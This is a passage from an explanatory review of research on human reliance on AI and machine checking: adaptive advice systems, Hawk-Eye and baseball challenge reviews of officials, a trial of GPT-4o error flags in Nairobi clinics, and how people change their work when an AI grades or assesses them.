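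estimated chance = average over the ten of [w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if not) + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 / (2 + distance)

If all ten are close matches at a distance of 0.5, each has a weight of 0.8. If the rules are right about seven of them, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66%. At a distance of 2, the weights would be 0.5 and the estimate would fall to 60%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing. The system then compares the estimate with the AI's confidence.

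In a test with 30 people, the rules predicted 80.7% of participants' later decisions. The average estimate of each person's accuracy correlated at 0.48 with their actual accuracy. When only the participant or only the AI was right, the method picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a method that followed the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence was above 70%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is not very large.

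They then tried three ways of using the estimates in an experiment with 293 people:

- **Direct display** showed both estimates on gauges, with a sentence stating which side was more likely to be right.
- **Adaptive workflow** asked for the participant's answer first if they were more likely to be right, and otherwise showed the AI's answer straight away.
- **Adaptive recommendation** always showed an explanation based on the facts of the case, but withheld the AI's answer if the participant was more likely to be right.

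All three led to more appropriate reliance than showing the AI's answer with its confidence, especially when the AI was wrong, and they also improved accuracy. Every participant went through the same preparation, so these gains are better evidence than the gains from calibration feedback that estimates of the user's accuracy can improve reliance.

Showing people the estimate directly works only if they believe it. Some participants doubted it, and according to *Are You Really Sure?*, this hindered the approach. Their doubts had some basis, since the estimates correlated only modestly with people's accuracy. Believing the estimate can also do harm. Ma and colleagues warn that a physician whose ability the system overestimates may become falsely confident in her diagnoses.

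The other two designs don't require users to believe the estimate, but they raise a problem of autonomy. Adaptive workflow deliberately uses anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, to steer them towards the AI when it seems more likely to be right. *Are You Really Sure?* objects that such nudges may compromise users' autonomy. Always showing the AI's answer first also anchors people, so arguably no order is neutral, but users then at least know what to expect. In adaptive workflow, the order depends on a judgement about users that they cannot see or dispute, and if that judgement is wrong, the design pushes them towards the worse answer. Explaining the rule would solve part of this problem, but it would also reveal the estimate, which users might again doubt.

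### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

The system in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) also withholds advice, but all it needs to know about the individual user is her current answer. Noti and Chen were partly responding to data from an earlier experiment in which people predicted how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. In 66% of cases, a person's first prediction was already at least as accurate as the algorithm's. When the person's first prediction was strictly more accurate, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's final prediction worse 32% of the time.

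Noti and Chen used 6,250 predictions by 250 earlier participants to train a second algorithm, which controls when users see the risk algorithm's advice. It uses the defendant's details, the risk algorithm's prediction and the user's first prediction to estimate whether the user's prediction is less accurate than the risk algorithm's. If so, the user sees the advice and can revise her prediction; otherwise, her first prediction stands.

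They tested this policy with 1,096 people recruited online, each of whom judged 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all predictions. For example, predicting a 30% risk for someone who goes on to break the terms scores 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The last column covers only cases where the person's first prediction differed from the advice.

| When participants saw the advice | Average score | Adopted the advice exactly |
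|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | – |

The learned policy was right in 74% of cases about whether to show advice, and people who used it made better predictions than people who always saw the advice. The last group had a policy that used the true outcomes. No real system could do this, but the group's score shows how much might be gained by timing the advice better.

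Noti and Chen describe the learned policy's results as on a par with the algorithm's because participants scored higher than the algorithm on a second measure, 1 minus the unsquared error. But that measure rewards exaggeration. If a defendant has a 30% risk, an honest prediction of 30% earns 0.58 on average, while a prediction of 0% earns 0.70. Participants did slightly worse than the algorithm on the squared score, which doesn't have this flaw. About a third of the defendants broke the terms, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78 on the squared score, the same as participants with the learned policy. The policy may therefore have worked largely by correcting predictions that were far off.

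The policy also changed which mistakes people made. Compared with people who always saw the advice, those with the learned policy wrongly classed fewer harmless defendants as high-risk (23% against 38%) but missed more of those who broke the terms (51% against 42%). This is partly because they had a higher threshold for calling a defendant high-risk. They were also somewhat better at telling the two groups apart, with a d′ of about 0.7 against 0.5, by the calculation used earlier for acceptance of advice. Whether a court would welcome the change depends on how it weighs the two errors.

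People were much more willing to adopt advice when they saw it only some of the time, even if it was shown at random. Among participants who saw it at random, those who saw it less often adopted it more readily. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice and begin to ignore it. Scarcity alone would also make people more likely to accept wrong advice, so it is useful mainly when a system is good at choosing when to give advice.

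Constant advice also made people almost stop predicting a risk of exactly zero, even in their first predictions. The algorithm never predicted zero, but people working alone did so in 10.5% of cases and were more accurate than usual when they did. People with the learned policy still predicted zero in 11.0% of cases. Selective advice may therefore help people keep the knowledge that makes their judgement worth combining with an AI's.

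### Adapting to the individual

Noti and Chen's policy treats two people identically if they give the same prediction for the same defendant, even if one usually follows bad advice and the other usually catches it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable during the study, and that people who over-relied may use different kinds of assistance differently from those who didn't. This suggests that adapting a system to each person could be useful.

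Personality questionnaires seem to be a poor way to predict over-reliance, because they were only marginally related to it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* instead suggests that the system could observe how someone uses its help and adjust as it goes. To measure over-reliance, the system would need data on which of its advice had been wrong.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, who earlier tested cognitive forcing functions, have built a system that adapts to the user in this way. According to *AI Recommendations*, an AlphaGalileo press release about their work, it uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from repeated feedback which actions lead to better results. Depending on the user's skill, how much she enjoys effortful thinking and how confident the AI is, the system gives a full recommendation, gives a partial explanation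 or withholds the answer. Its designers can set it to maximise either the accuracy of the user's decisions now or how much she learns over time.

In two experiments, 316 and 964 participants took a test of their initial skill and answered a questionnaire on whether they enjoyed thinking hard, then chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Those whose AI support was set to maximise accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. AlphaGalileo also reports that people and the AI together often outperformed either alone.

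The choice between accuracy and learning as the system's goal matters because the two can conflict. Showing a novice the answer may be the best way to get today's patient the right programme, but the novice may learn more by working it out herself. An employer might prefer accuracy when the worker would prefer to learn. A worker who doesn't know which goal the system is designed for can't tell whether it withholds an answer because she is likely to be right or because she needs the practice.

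### Estimates need known outcomes

All these systems depend on past cases with known correct answers, and such cases are often scarce or unrepresentative. The data behind Noti and Chen's risk algorithm came entirely from defendants who had been released, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have broken the terms of release. A clinic has a similar problem when a child with a suspected viral infection doesn't come back, because she may have recovered or her parents may have taken her elsewhere.

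Even where outcomes are known, one person rarely provides enough of them to estimate her accuracy precisely. Someone who gets 14 of 20 answers right has an observed accuracy of 70%, but her true accuracy could easily be between about 50% and 90%. That range is too wide to show whether she should defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time. If she gets 70 of 100 right, the range narrows to roughly 61% to 79%, which still includes 75%. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that conventional calibration training often needs 100 or more answers before it can offer personal feedback. A clinician who sees ten similar infections a month would need ten months to reach 100, and she or the software may have changed by then.

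Ma and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing a person's rules on other people's records, so they don't need to know how her own decisions turned out. This works only if rules can capture how she thinks, and they note that some people decide by intuition. Noti and Chen avoid the problem by pooling data from many users. Their estimate describes the people who typically give a particular answer rather than the individual user, so an expert with an unusual but correct view may see advice against it because most people who hold that view are wrong.

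## What changes when a machine checks professional decisions?

A machine can also check a decision after a professional has made it. Tennis and baseball have let tracking systems overturn officials' calls, and the Nairobi clinics described earlier use software that warns clinicians about possible mistakes during a visit. Studies of these systems show how experienced people respond to machine assessment in their ordinary work. The sports studies show only how review changes decisions, because officials get no advice before making a call. The clinic study also provides evidence about how review changes reliance.

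### Line calls in tennis

David Almog and three colleagues studied the arrival of Hawk-Eye review in men's professional tennis in 2006. In the November 2026 version of *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, they compare 109 matches from tournaments without review to 589 from tournaments with it. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the official's call was right.

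Hawk-Eye cameras were already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls, so the researchers could judge both groups of matches by the same standard. The system's average error is 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of a tennis ball. The location records didn't include the officials' first calls, so the researchers inferred them from challenge records and what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, an official had probably called it in.

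Without review, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed less than 20 mm outside the line. With review, this rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, while the rate of wrong "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line was 4.1 points lower. Officials therefore seem to have become more willing to call close balls in. They did so for 49.0% of balls within 20 mm of the line with review, compared with 42.8% without it.

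Neither change in the error rates is estimated precisely. The 95% confidence interval for wrong "in" calls runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 16.3, and the interval for wrong "out" calls runs from a fall of 11.4 to a rise of 4.0. Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence. The change in errors just outside the line was 14.5 points higher than the average change in the first 40 mm inside it, with an interval of 1.7 to 25.9.

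Nobody assigned review to tournaments at random, so something else may have changed as well. The matches without review were mostly earlier, and more of them came from top-tier tournaments. When the researchers kept only tournaments observed both with and without review, the 14.5-point difference fell to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152), though only 17 of the 35 tournaments remained. A senior official from the period told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that training and the pool of umpires had stayed much the same.

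Officials' calls within a single match also suggest that review caused the shift, and differences between tournaments cannot explain this pattern. Officials called more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and fewer after it overturned an "in" call. Both changes were larger than those after Hawk-Eye upheld the same kind of call, by 11.5 points for "out" calls (p = 0.004) and 6.7 points for "in" calls (p = 0.078). Players choose when to challenge, so these comparisons are not conclusive.

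### Why officials might prefer to call a ball in

Officials who only wanted to be overturned less often should have called more balls out. Among wrong calls within 100 mm of the line, challenges overturned 33.8% of "in" calls but only 21.6% of "out" calls. By the logic of the decision threshold described earlier, fear of reversal would push officials towards "in" only if they found having an "out" call overturned at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as having an "in" call overturned.

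Almog and colleagues think an overturned "out" call may well be worse for officials than an overturned "in" call, because the chair umpire then has to make a disputable choice between awarding the point and replaying it, based on whether the player facing the shot could have returned it. Officials seemed to react more strongly to overturned "out" calls. Each one shifted their later calls by 8.9 points more than an overturned "in" call did (p = 0.032), although an analysis that made fewer assumptions did not clearly confirm the difference.

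*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, a baseball study by Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), describes an earlier version of the tennis study that used a formal model to explain the shift as a result of the psychological cost of being overruled. That version also reported fewer errors overall on close calls. In the November 2026 version, the overall fall is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for differences between matches. Shame and embarrassment are now only one possible reason for the shift, alongside reputation, learning and the awkward remedy, and the researchers say that their data cannot separate these.

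Learning could explain the direction of the shift even if officials did not fear being overruled. Without review, they called "out" on most balls within 20 mm of the line, which the researchers link to a known error in how people see moving objects. Seeing their mistakes on the stadium screen may have taught officials to correct for it. A simpler rule for overturned "out" calls might undo the shift if officials were avoiding an awkward decision, but it would make little difference if they were correcting an old bias.

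### Did officials take less care?

In the overall tennis results, the rate of wrong first calls on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review (95% confidence interval from about 2.7 points lower to about 0.5 points higher). A large drop in accuracy is therefore unlikely. The researchers could not observe effort directly, but these results give little support to the worry that people take less care when review can correct their mistakes.

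The average conceals a difference between serves and other shots:

| Change in the rate of wrong calls with review | Serves | Other shots |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 mm of the line | +7.3 points | −3.1 points (could be chance) |
| 20 to 100 mm from the line | −1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| All balls within 100 mm | 0.0 points | −2.3 points (borderline significant) |

Officials became worse at calling the closest serves, where their error rate rose from about 32% to 39%. Serves in these matches averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h, so paying more attention may have helped less on serves. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, offers a related explanation in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* The official judging a serve knows roughly when and where the ball will land, while the rest of the court requires more general attention. Martin thinks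 review changed how officials decided on serves and how attentive they were to other shots. If he is right, the extra errors on close serves came from a greater readiness to call balls in. But the results don't rule out that officials also took less care over serves.

Tennis is also a mild test of the worry that people will relax if a machine can catch their mistakes. Challenges corrected only about 28% of wrong calls near the line, and every correction took place in front of a crowd. A system that quietly fixed nearly every mistake would give people more reason to relax.

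### What review is worth

An organisation deciding whether to buy a review system might count its workers' current mistakes and estimate how many the system would correct. That estimate will be wrong if workers change their decisions once they know about the review. Almog and colleagues compare it with what happened in tennis:

| Errors per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Wrong "in" | Wrong "out" | Total |
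|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, if officials' first calls had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| With review, officials' actual first calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

The simple estimate is that review removes 3.7 errors per 100 calls, but the actual difference was 4.9. If both kinds of error are equally bad and correcting them costs nothing, review is worth about 32% more than the simple estimate suggests. The researchers assume that a week of Hawk-Eye on one court cost $50,000 and included 625 close calls. At that price, the system pays for itself if avoiding an error is worth at least $1,645, compared with $2,174 under the simple estimate.

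Officials made more wrong "in" calls under review, so the simple estimate is too generous if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call. In medicine, one kind of error can be at least that much worse than the other. If a warning system led doctors to order fewer needless tests but miss serious infections slightly more often, total errors might fall while patients became worse off.

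Corrections also have drawbacks, since a replayed point may not end as the original rally would have. If correcting an error did as much harm as leaving it alone, machine checks would help only by leading officials to make fewer mistakes.

These figures are best taken as an illustration because they use raw error rates and attribute the whole difference between the two groups of tournaments to review, although the fall in first-call errors was not statistically significant after adjustment. The benefit of the corrections themselves is much more certain. Martin told Kellogg Insight that final decisions in tennis are far better with Hawk-Eye, regardless of what happened to the first calls.

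### Balls and strikes in baseball

When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the home-plate umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls. A camera system then shows publicly where the pitch went, and its ruling is final. Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps a challenge that succeeds. Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges from 2026, 54% of which succeeded.

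For each edge of the zone, they estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, which is the decision threshold, and how sharp the switch was, which reflects how well umpires can tell close pitches apart. In 2026, the threshold moved inwards at the bottom and both sides of the zone, further than the trend over the previous eleven seasons predicted. The sharpness of the switch stayed close to its trend. Umpires had apparently become stricter about what counted as a strike, but no better than expected at telling strikes from balls.

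As in tennis, the two kinds of error changed differently. Among ordinary fastballs near an edge of the strike zone, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of the pitches outside the zone in 2026, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. They called balls on 15.4% of the pitches inside it, barely changed from 15.3%. With changeups, which are slower, the rate of wrongly called strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2%, but the rate of wrongly called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

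However, the league also redefined the strike zone in 2026. The automated zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide and reaching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The older rulebook defined a three-dimensional space whose top and bottom depended on the batter's stance. Umpires may have called fewer strikes because they wanted to avoid reversals, or because they were applying the new definition.

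Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 zone and adjusted for differences between the official zones, but acknowledge that either change could explain the shift. Both changes affected all the umpires at once, so there was no comparison group. The error rates for earlier seasons are also hard to interpret, because some calls that were wrong by the 2026 definition may have been right when umpires made them.

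The new definition is less of a problem when comparing calls within the 2026 season. After the system overturned a "ball", meaning the umpire's zone was too small, umpires called more strikes near the same edge for the rest of the game than after an upheld challenge (p = 0.014). After an overturned "strike", they seemed to call fewer strikes, but this could be chance (p = 0.145). The researchers found no sign of either adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, although they could have missed a small one.

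A single reversal therefore seems to have a brief effect. The shift over the whole season must have another source, such as the new definition, the constant possibility of a challenge, or many reversals adding up. Almog and colleagues cite *Avoiding Being Caught* (2026), in which Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues found that unequal pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game. This supports the idea that umpires respond to the chance of being overturned as well as to the new definition.

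Players also left many wrong calls unchallenged, and they seemed to base their challenges more on what they could see than on the exact shape of the automated zone. Umpires therefore get public corrections only on the mistakes that players challenge. An umpire who learned from these corrections alone might fix the errors that players notice and keep making the others.

Before 2026, umpires tended to give a smaller strike zone to batters with several All-Star selections, an apparent bias in their favour. The gap between them and other batters narrowed in 2026, when machine review was in use. But as in earlier seasons, the zone was largest when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and smallest when he had two strikes and no balls.

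### Umpires who lost a machine's help

People who have a machine as a safety net may also lose skill, even if they are careful. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied professional baseball leagues that gave umpires robot assistance with ball-strike calls and later took it away. Umpires were more accurate with the assistance, but after they lost it, their accuracy fell well below its original level.

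Umpires who had used the assistance for longer lost more accuracy, and those who had used it for a full season had not fully recovered by the end of the next one. Cho compared the decline with what happened after the pandemic cancelled a season, and concluded that lack of practice alone does not explain it. Umpires became worse not only at ball-strike calls but also at judging whether a runner was safe.

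This finding is compatible with the tennis results. Cho's umpires had a machine's help as they made their calls, while tennis officials still had to judge every ball before any review. Having to decide first may protect people's skill, much as cognitive forcing functions are meant to protect their thinking. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but Cho's result does show that a person's accuracy with a machine's help can be a poor guide to their accuracy without it.

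### Coloured flags in Nairobi clinics

The software that Korom and colleagues studied runs in clinics owned by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, checks it and returns one of three colours:

- **Green** is a tick that means the software found no problem.
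- **Yellow** is a ringing bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- **Red** is a pop-up for a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

The clinician can acknowledge a red flag and leave the decision as it was, so the software never overrules anyone.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the flags to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. After some clinicians left, 57 had the flags and 49 did not. For those without flags, the software ran silently and recorded the flags it would have shown. The abstract reports 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each record came from. The table covers the main period, from March onwards.

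| Type of error | Reduction with flags | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. Clinicians with the flags still made many mistakes by the reviewers' standard. Reviewers of the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the exact rates are uncertain. That disagreement alone is no reason to expect a bias towards either group.

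It is less clear whether patients benefited. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with flags said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect a difference this small. Patients' behaviour after a visit may also be a poor measure of their care. Patients given medicines that reviewers judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%).

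The flags also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without them, a serious delay for a busy clinic. Most of the extra time was spent on visits in which the software had run many checks.

Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote nearly all of the paper. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the reviewing doctors. Both organisations stood to gain from a good result. Random assignment and blind review limit how much this could have influenced the results, but they would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the software confirmed them.

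### Getting clinicians to act on the flags

In the first month, clinicians who saw the flags left red flags unresolved almost as often as the other group would have. Diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, but both drops could be due to chance. Some clinicians usually wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when a warning was of little use.

Penda then began to promote the tool actively. It appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to explain the tool, coached individual clinicians and told each of them how their rate of unresolved red flags compared with their peers'. Many were surprised by where they stood. By the end of the study, 20% of visits in the group with flags ended with an unresolved red flag, compared with 40% in the other group.

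Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during the first month engineers also fixed a fault that had delayed the flags and kept revising the instructions that determined when the software raised one. That month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the software had raised several red flags, some of which recommended oxygen. Red flags did not appear reliably at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the ones for this infant.

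Too many visible warnings can also cause alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to them. This is a form of the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley traced to false alarms. According to Korom and colleagues, early tests produced red flags for so many missing details of a patient's history that clinicians would have had to change their note-taking dramatically to satisfy them all, so Penda made the standard more lenient. Another fault was that acknowledging one red flag made the software check the next section before the clinician had finished it, which could produce another red flag, and so on.

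An earlier version of the tool avoided interrupting clinicians by giving feedback only on request, but they used it in about 60% of visits. The version with coloured flags was meant to interrupt them only for serious problems, but some still complained of alert fatigue in a survey at the end of the study. This evidence comes from Penda's own account of designing the tool. The study did not vary the number of flags, so it cannot show how many are too many.

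### When a clinician should reject a flag

The reviewing doctors' ratings give some idea of how often the flags were right. The table covers the last flag of each visit, including the silent flags in the group that could not see them.

| Last flag | Diagnosis: reviewers found an error | Treatment: reviewers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

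The colours were informative but far from conclusive. Reviewers found no serious error in more than half of the diagnoses that still had a red flag at the end of the visit. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear connection with errors. Clinicians therefore had good reason to reject some red flags.

Penda's main measure of success, the rate of unresolved red flags, counted every rejected flag as a failure, whether or not the clinician was right to reject it. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, it counted correct refusals as under-reliance. One clinician complained that the software gave a red flag for prescribing injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting up all other medicine. A clinician who wanted a better ranking would have had a reason to follow the software anyway.

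By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool had no unresolved red flags. Some may have resolved every problem well, while others may have followed bad warnings. Errors fell overall, so acting on the flags more often probably did more good than harm, but this measure doesn't show which clinicians relied on them appropriately.

### Public reversal and private warning

The sports systems and the clinic software check people in quite different ways:

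| | Tennis and baseball | Nairobi clinics |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the check | A player's challenge | The clinician finishing a section of the record |
| When the result appears | After the call | Before the visit ends |
| Who sees it | Officials, players and the crowd | The clinician, and later Penda's managers |
| Who has the final say | The machine | The clinician |

A public reversal can affect only later calls, whereas a private warning lets the clinician correct the decision before it reaches the patient. The warning should therefore cause less embarrassment, but it is also more tempting to rely on. A clinician could write down the first plan that comes to mind and wait to see whether the software flags it.

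In the clinic study, Korom and colleagues found no sign that clinicians had become careless because they expected the software to catch their mistakes. If they had, the share of visits in which the software's first response on any part of the record was red should have risen. Among clinicians who could see the flags, this share fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%.

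However, the warnings were not entirely private, because Penda tracked each clinician's unresolved red flags, told clinicians their rankings and praised those who used the tool well. These incentives may have kept clinicians careful, so a clinic that installed the same software without them might see a different result.

The machine's accuracy also matters. An umpire can hardly argue with a measurement that is usually within a few millimetres of the truth, but a clinician may know something about the patient that the software does not. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best to other highly accurate systems, because people can reasonably blame a less reliable machine when it reverses their decision. The settings differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether public or private correction works better. Finding out would require testing both types of correction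 on the same kind of professional doing the same task.

### Learning medicine or learning to satisfy the software

Korom and colleagues interpret the fall in red flags on clinicians' first responses as evidence that clinicians learned from the software. They estimate that, by the end of the study, clinicians with the tool avoided one important treatment error on their first attempt for every seven to ten patients. But the software checks only what clinicians write, so someone who learns which details it checks for can get fewer red flags without treating patients any differently.

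Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to do well on it, as a possible explanation for one of their results. Human doctors and two OpenAI language models both rated the records, and the models' ratings showed larger improvements. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 13% in the doctors', while history-taking errors fell by 47% and 32%. One would expect this gap if clinicians had partly learned to write records that a language model rates highly.

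The doctors' ratings suggest that the change was more than that, since the doctors did not know about the software and still found fewer errors. But they judged care from the written record, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the flags and 490 without. A clinician who had always asked about allergies, but only now wrote down the answer, would seem to have improved. This problem could especially affect history-taking, which had the largest reduction in errors. Reviewers also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions. Better notes alone are less likely to explain that result, although a fuller note can make a doubtful prescription look reasonable.

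Better notes can also help the patient, for instance when another clinician takes over. Some of what the software checks for is also good care in itself. It gave a red flag when vital signs such as temperature were missing, so a clinician who wanted to avoid the flag had a reason to measure them.

Even a real improvement in care might not last without the flags. A clinician may measure a child's temperature only because she knows the software will stop her if she doesn't. The leagues took away umpires' assistance, so Cho could see what the umpires had lost, but Penda's clinicians kept the flags until the study ended. A better test would switch the flags off for some clinicians at random, then send them trained actors who describe the symptoms of a known illness. Researchers could then compare what each clinician asked, measured and prescribed with what she wrote down.

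## How do people work when AI grades them or their use of AI is watched?

Machines review the decisions of umpires and clinicians one at a time. Many other workers get a score for a whole piece of work, and companies increasingly use AI to produce these scores, which affect workers' pay or their chance of another job. The software people use at work can also record how often they follow its advice, and an employer may look at that record. Both kinds of scrutiny can change how people work, including how much they rely on AI.

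### Writing captions for ChatGPT or a graduate student

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, compared people who wrote for an AI grader with people who wrote for a human one. They paid 208 people in the United States $8 each to describe 20 photographs of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges, in 150 to 400 characters per photograph. About half, chosen at random, learned that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the rest learned that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. The grader would judge how interesting, effortful and accurate each caption was, and each caption in the top 30% for its photograph would earn the writer another $1.

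Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions on a scale from 0 to 9:

| | Captions for a graduate student | Captions for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Contained pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

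ChatGPT and the students ranked the two groups' captions differently, largely because the students gave more credit for length. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the grades students gave but only 0.5 to ChatGPT's. The captions written for ChatGPT to grade were 22 characters longer, which should have earned them about 0.22 points more from the students. They earned only 0.10 more, so at equal length the students' grades for them would have been about 0.12 points lower. By the same calculation, ChatGPT's grades for them would have been about 0.38 points lower. Almog and colleagues estimated that quality fell by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on who graded the captions and how they set up ChatGPT.

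An employer might not mind this. The choice of grader affected length as well as quality, so comparing captions of equal length leaves out part of its effect. By announcing an AI grader, an employer would get captions that were slightly better by the students' standards but worse by ChatGPT's. AI grading was also far cheaper. Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and a day of programming, compared with $6,480 for the students.

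### Did people use more outside help?

The researchers could not see what participants did outside the experiment's web page, so they treated pasted text as a sign that someone had used an outside tool, such as ChatGPT. This sign is imperfect because people can paste their own drafts or retype an AI's text. They can also use AI without copying its text. One participant reported asking ChatGPT what a white umbrella in a photograph was for, which may not have involved pasting.

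Almog and colleagues therefore also offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether AI-detection software would attribute any of their captions to ChatGPT. Twenty-nine predicted that it would, while 13 had said yes when asked directly whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT. The 29 included 13 of the 26 people who had pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and 13 people who had never pasted any. This measure also suggested more AI use among people who wrote for ChatGPT, although it records what people expected the detector to find rather than whether they used AI.

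The 9.7-percentage-point rise in pasting is less certain than its reported p-value (below 0.0001) suggests. The test appears to treat all 4,160 captions as independent, but 26 heavy users produced roughly three-quarters of the captions with pasted text. If each person had pasted either every time or never, the difference would be about 21 people out of 105 compared with 11 out of 103, which is only borderline significant.

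More outside help does not seem to explain the lower quality of captions written for ChatGPT. Captions with pasted text tended to get better grades, so the extra pasting should have raised that group's average. ChatGPT also preferred the captions written for a student, both among captions with pasted text and among those without. Pasting does explain the difference in time, since captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long. But these comparisons are less reliable than the original one between randomly assigned groups. For instance, if having an AI grader led some of the better writers to paste, that group's captions without pasted text would look worse even if nobody had taken less care.

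The payment rule makes it unlikely that participants took less care because they expected an AI to grade leniently. They competed only with people who had the same kind of grader, and 30% of captions in each group earned a bonus, so a lenient grader would not have made a bonus easier to win.

Almog and colleagues suggest that people may try harder for a human because they value a human's approval. When asked how happy a high score would make them, apart from the money, participants with a human grader gave higher ratings than those with ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). The researchers also think those who wrote for a student may have kept their captions short because they wrongly expected a human to prefer concise writing. The experiment did not vary these feelings or expectations separately, so it cannot show whether either caused the difference.

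### Guessing what an AI assessor wants

People describe themselves differently depending on what they think an assessor prefers. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies, mostly about applying for a job, a college or a paid research pool, with 13,342 participants in total. People generally described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them.

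People in one study described themselves as more analytical when they expected to be assessed, especially by an AI. The 1,138 participants rated how analytically they approached tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody mentioned assessment, 5.60 when people expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. The participants rated themselves again at least four days later, many of them for the other kind of assessor. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them might have changed their scores that much even with the same kind of assessor, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice.

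The effect persisted when the answers had consequences. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes by how well they described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they joined the research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the four analytical attributes slightly higher. The median sum of the four ranks was 16 rather than 18, on a scale from 10 to 26.

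Goergen and colleagues then tested the reason for this shift by changing what people believed about the algorithm. In one experiment, some participants had to write down why their expectations about it might be wrong, and they then described themselves much as people with a human assessor did. In a second experiment, participants had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and they described themselves as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor did. This is good evidence that beliefs about AI cause the shift, although the second instruction was also a hint about which answers the algorithm might reward.

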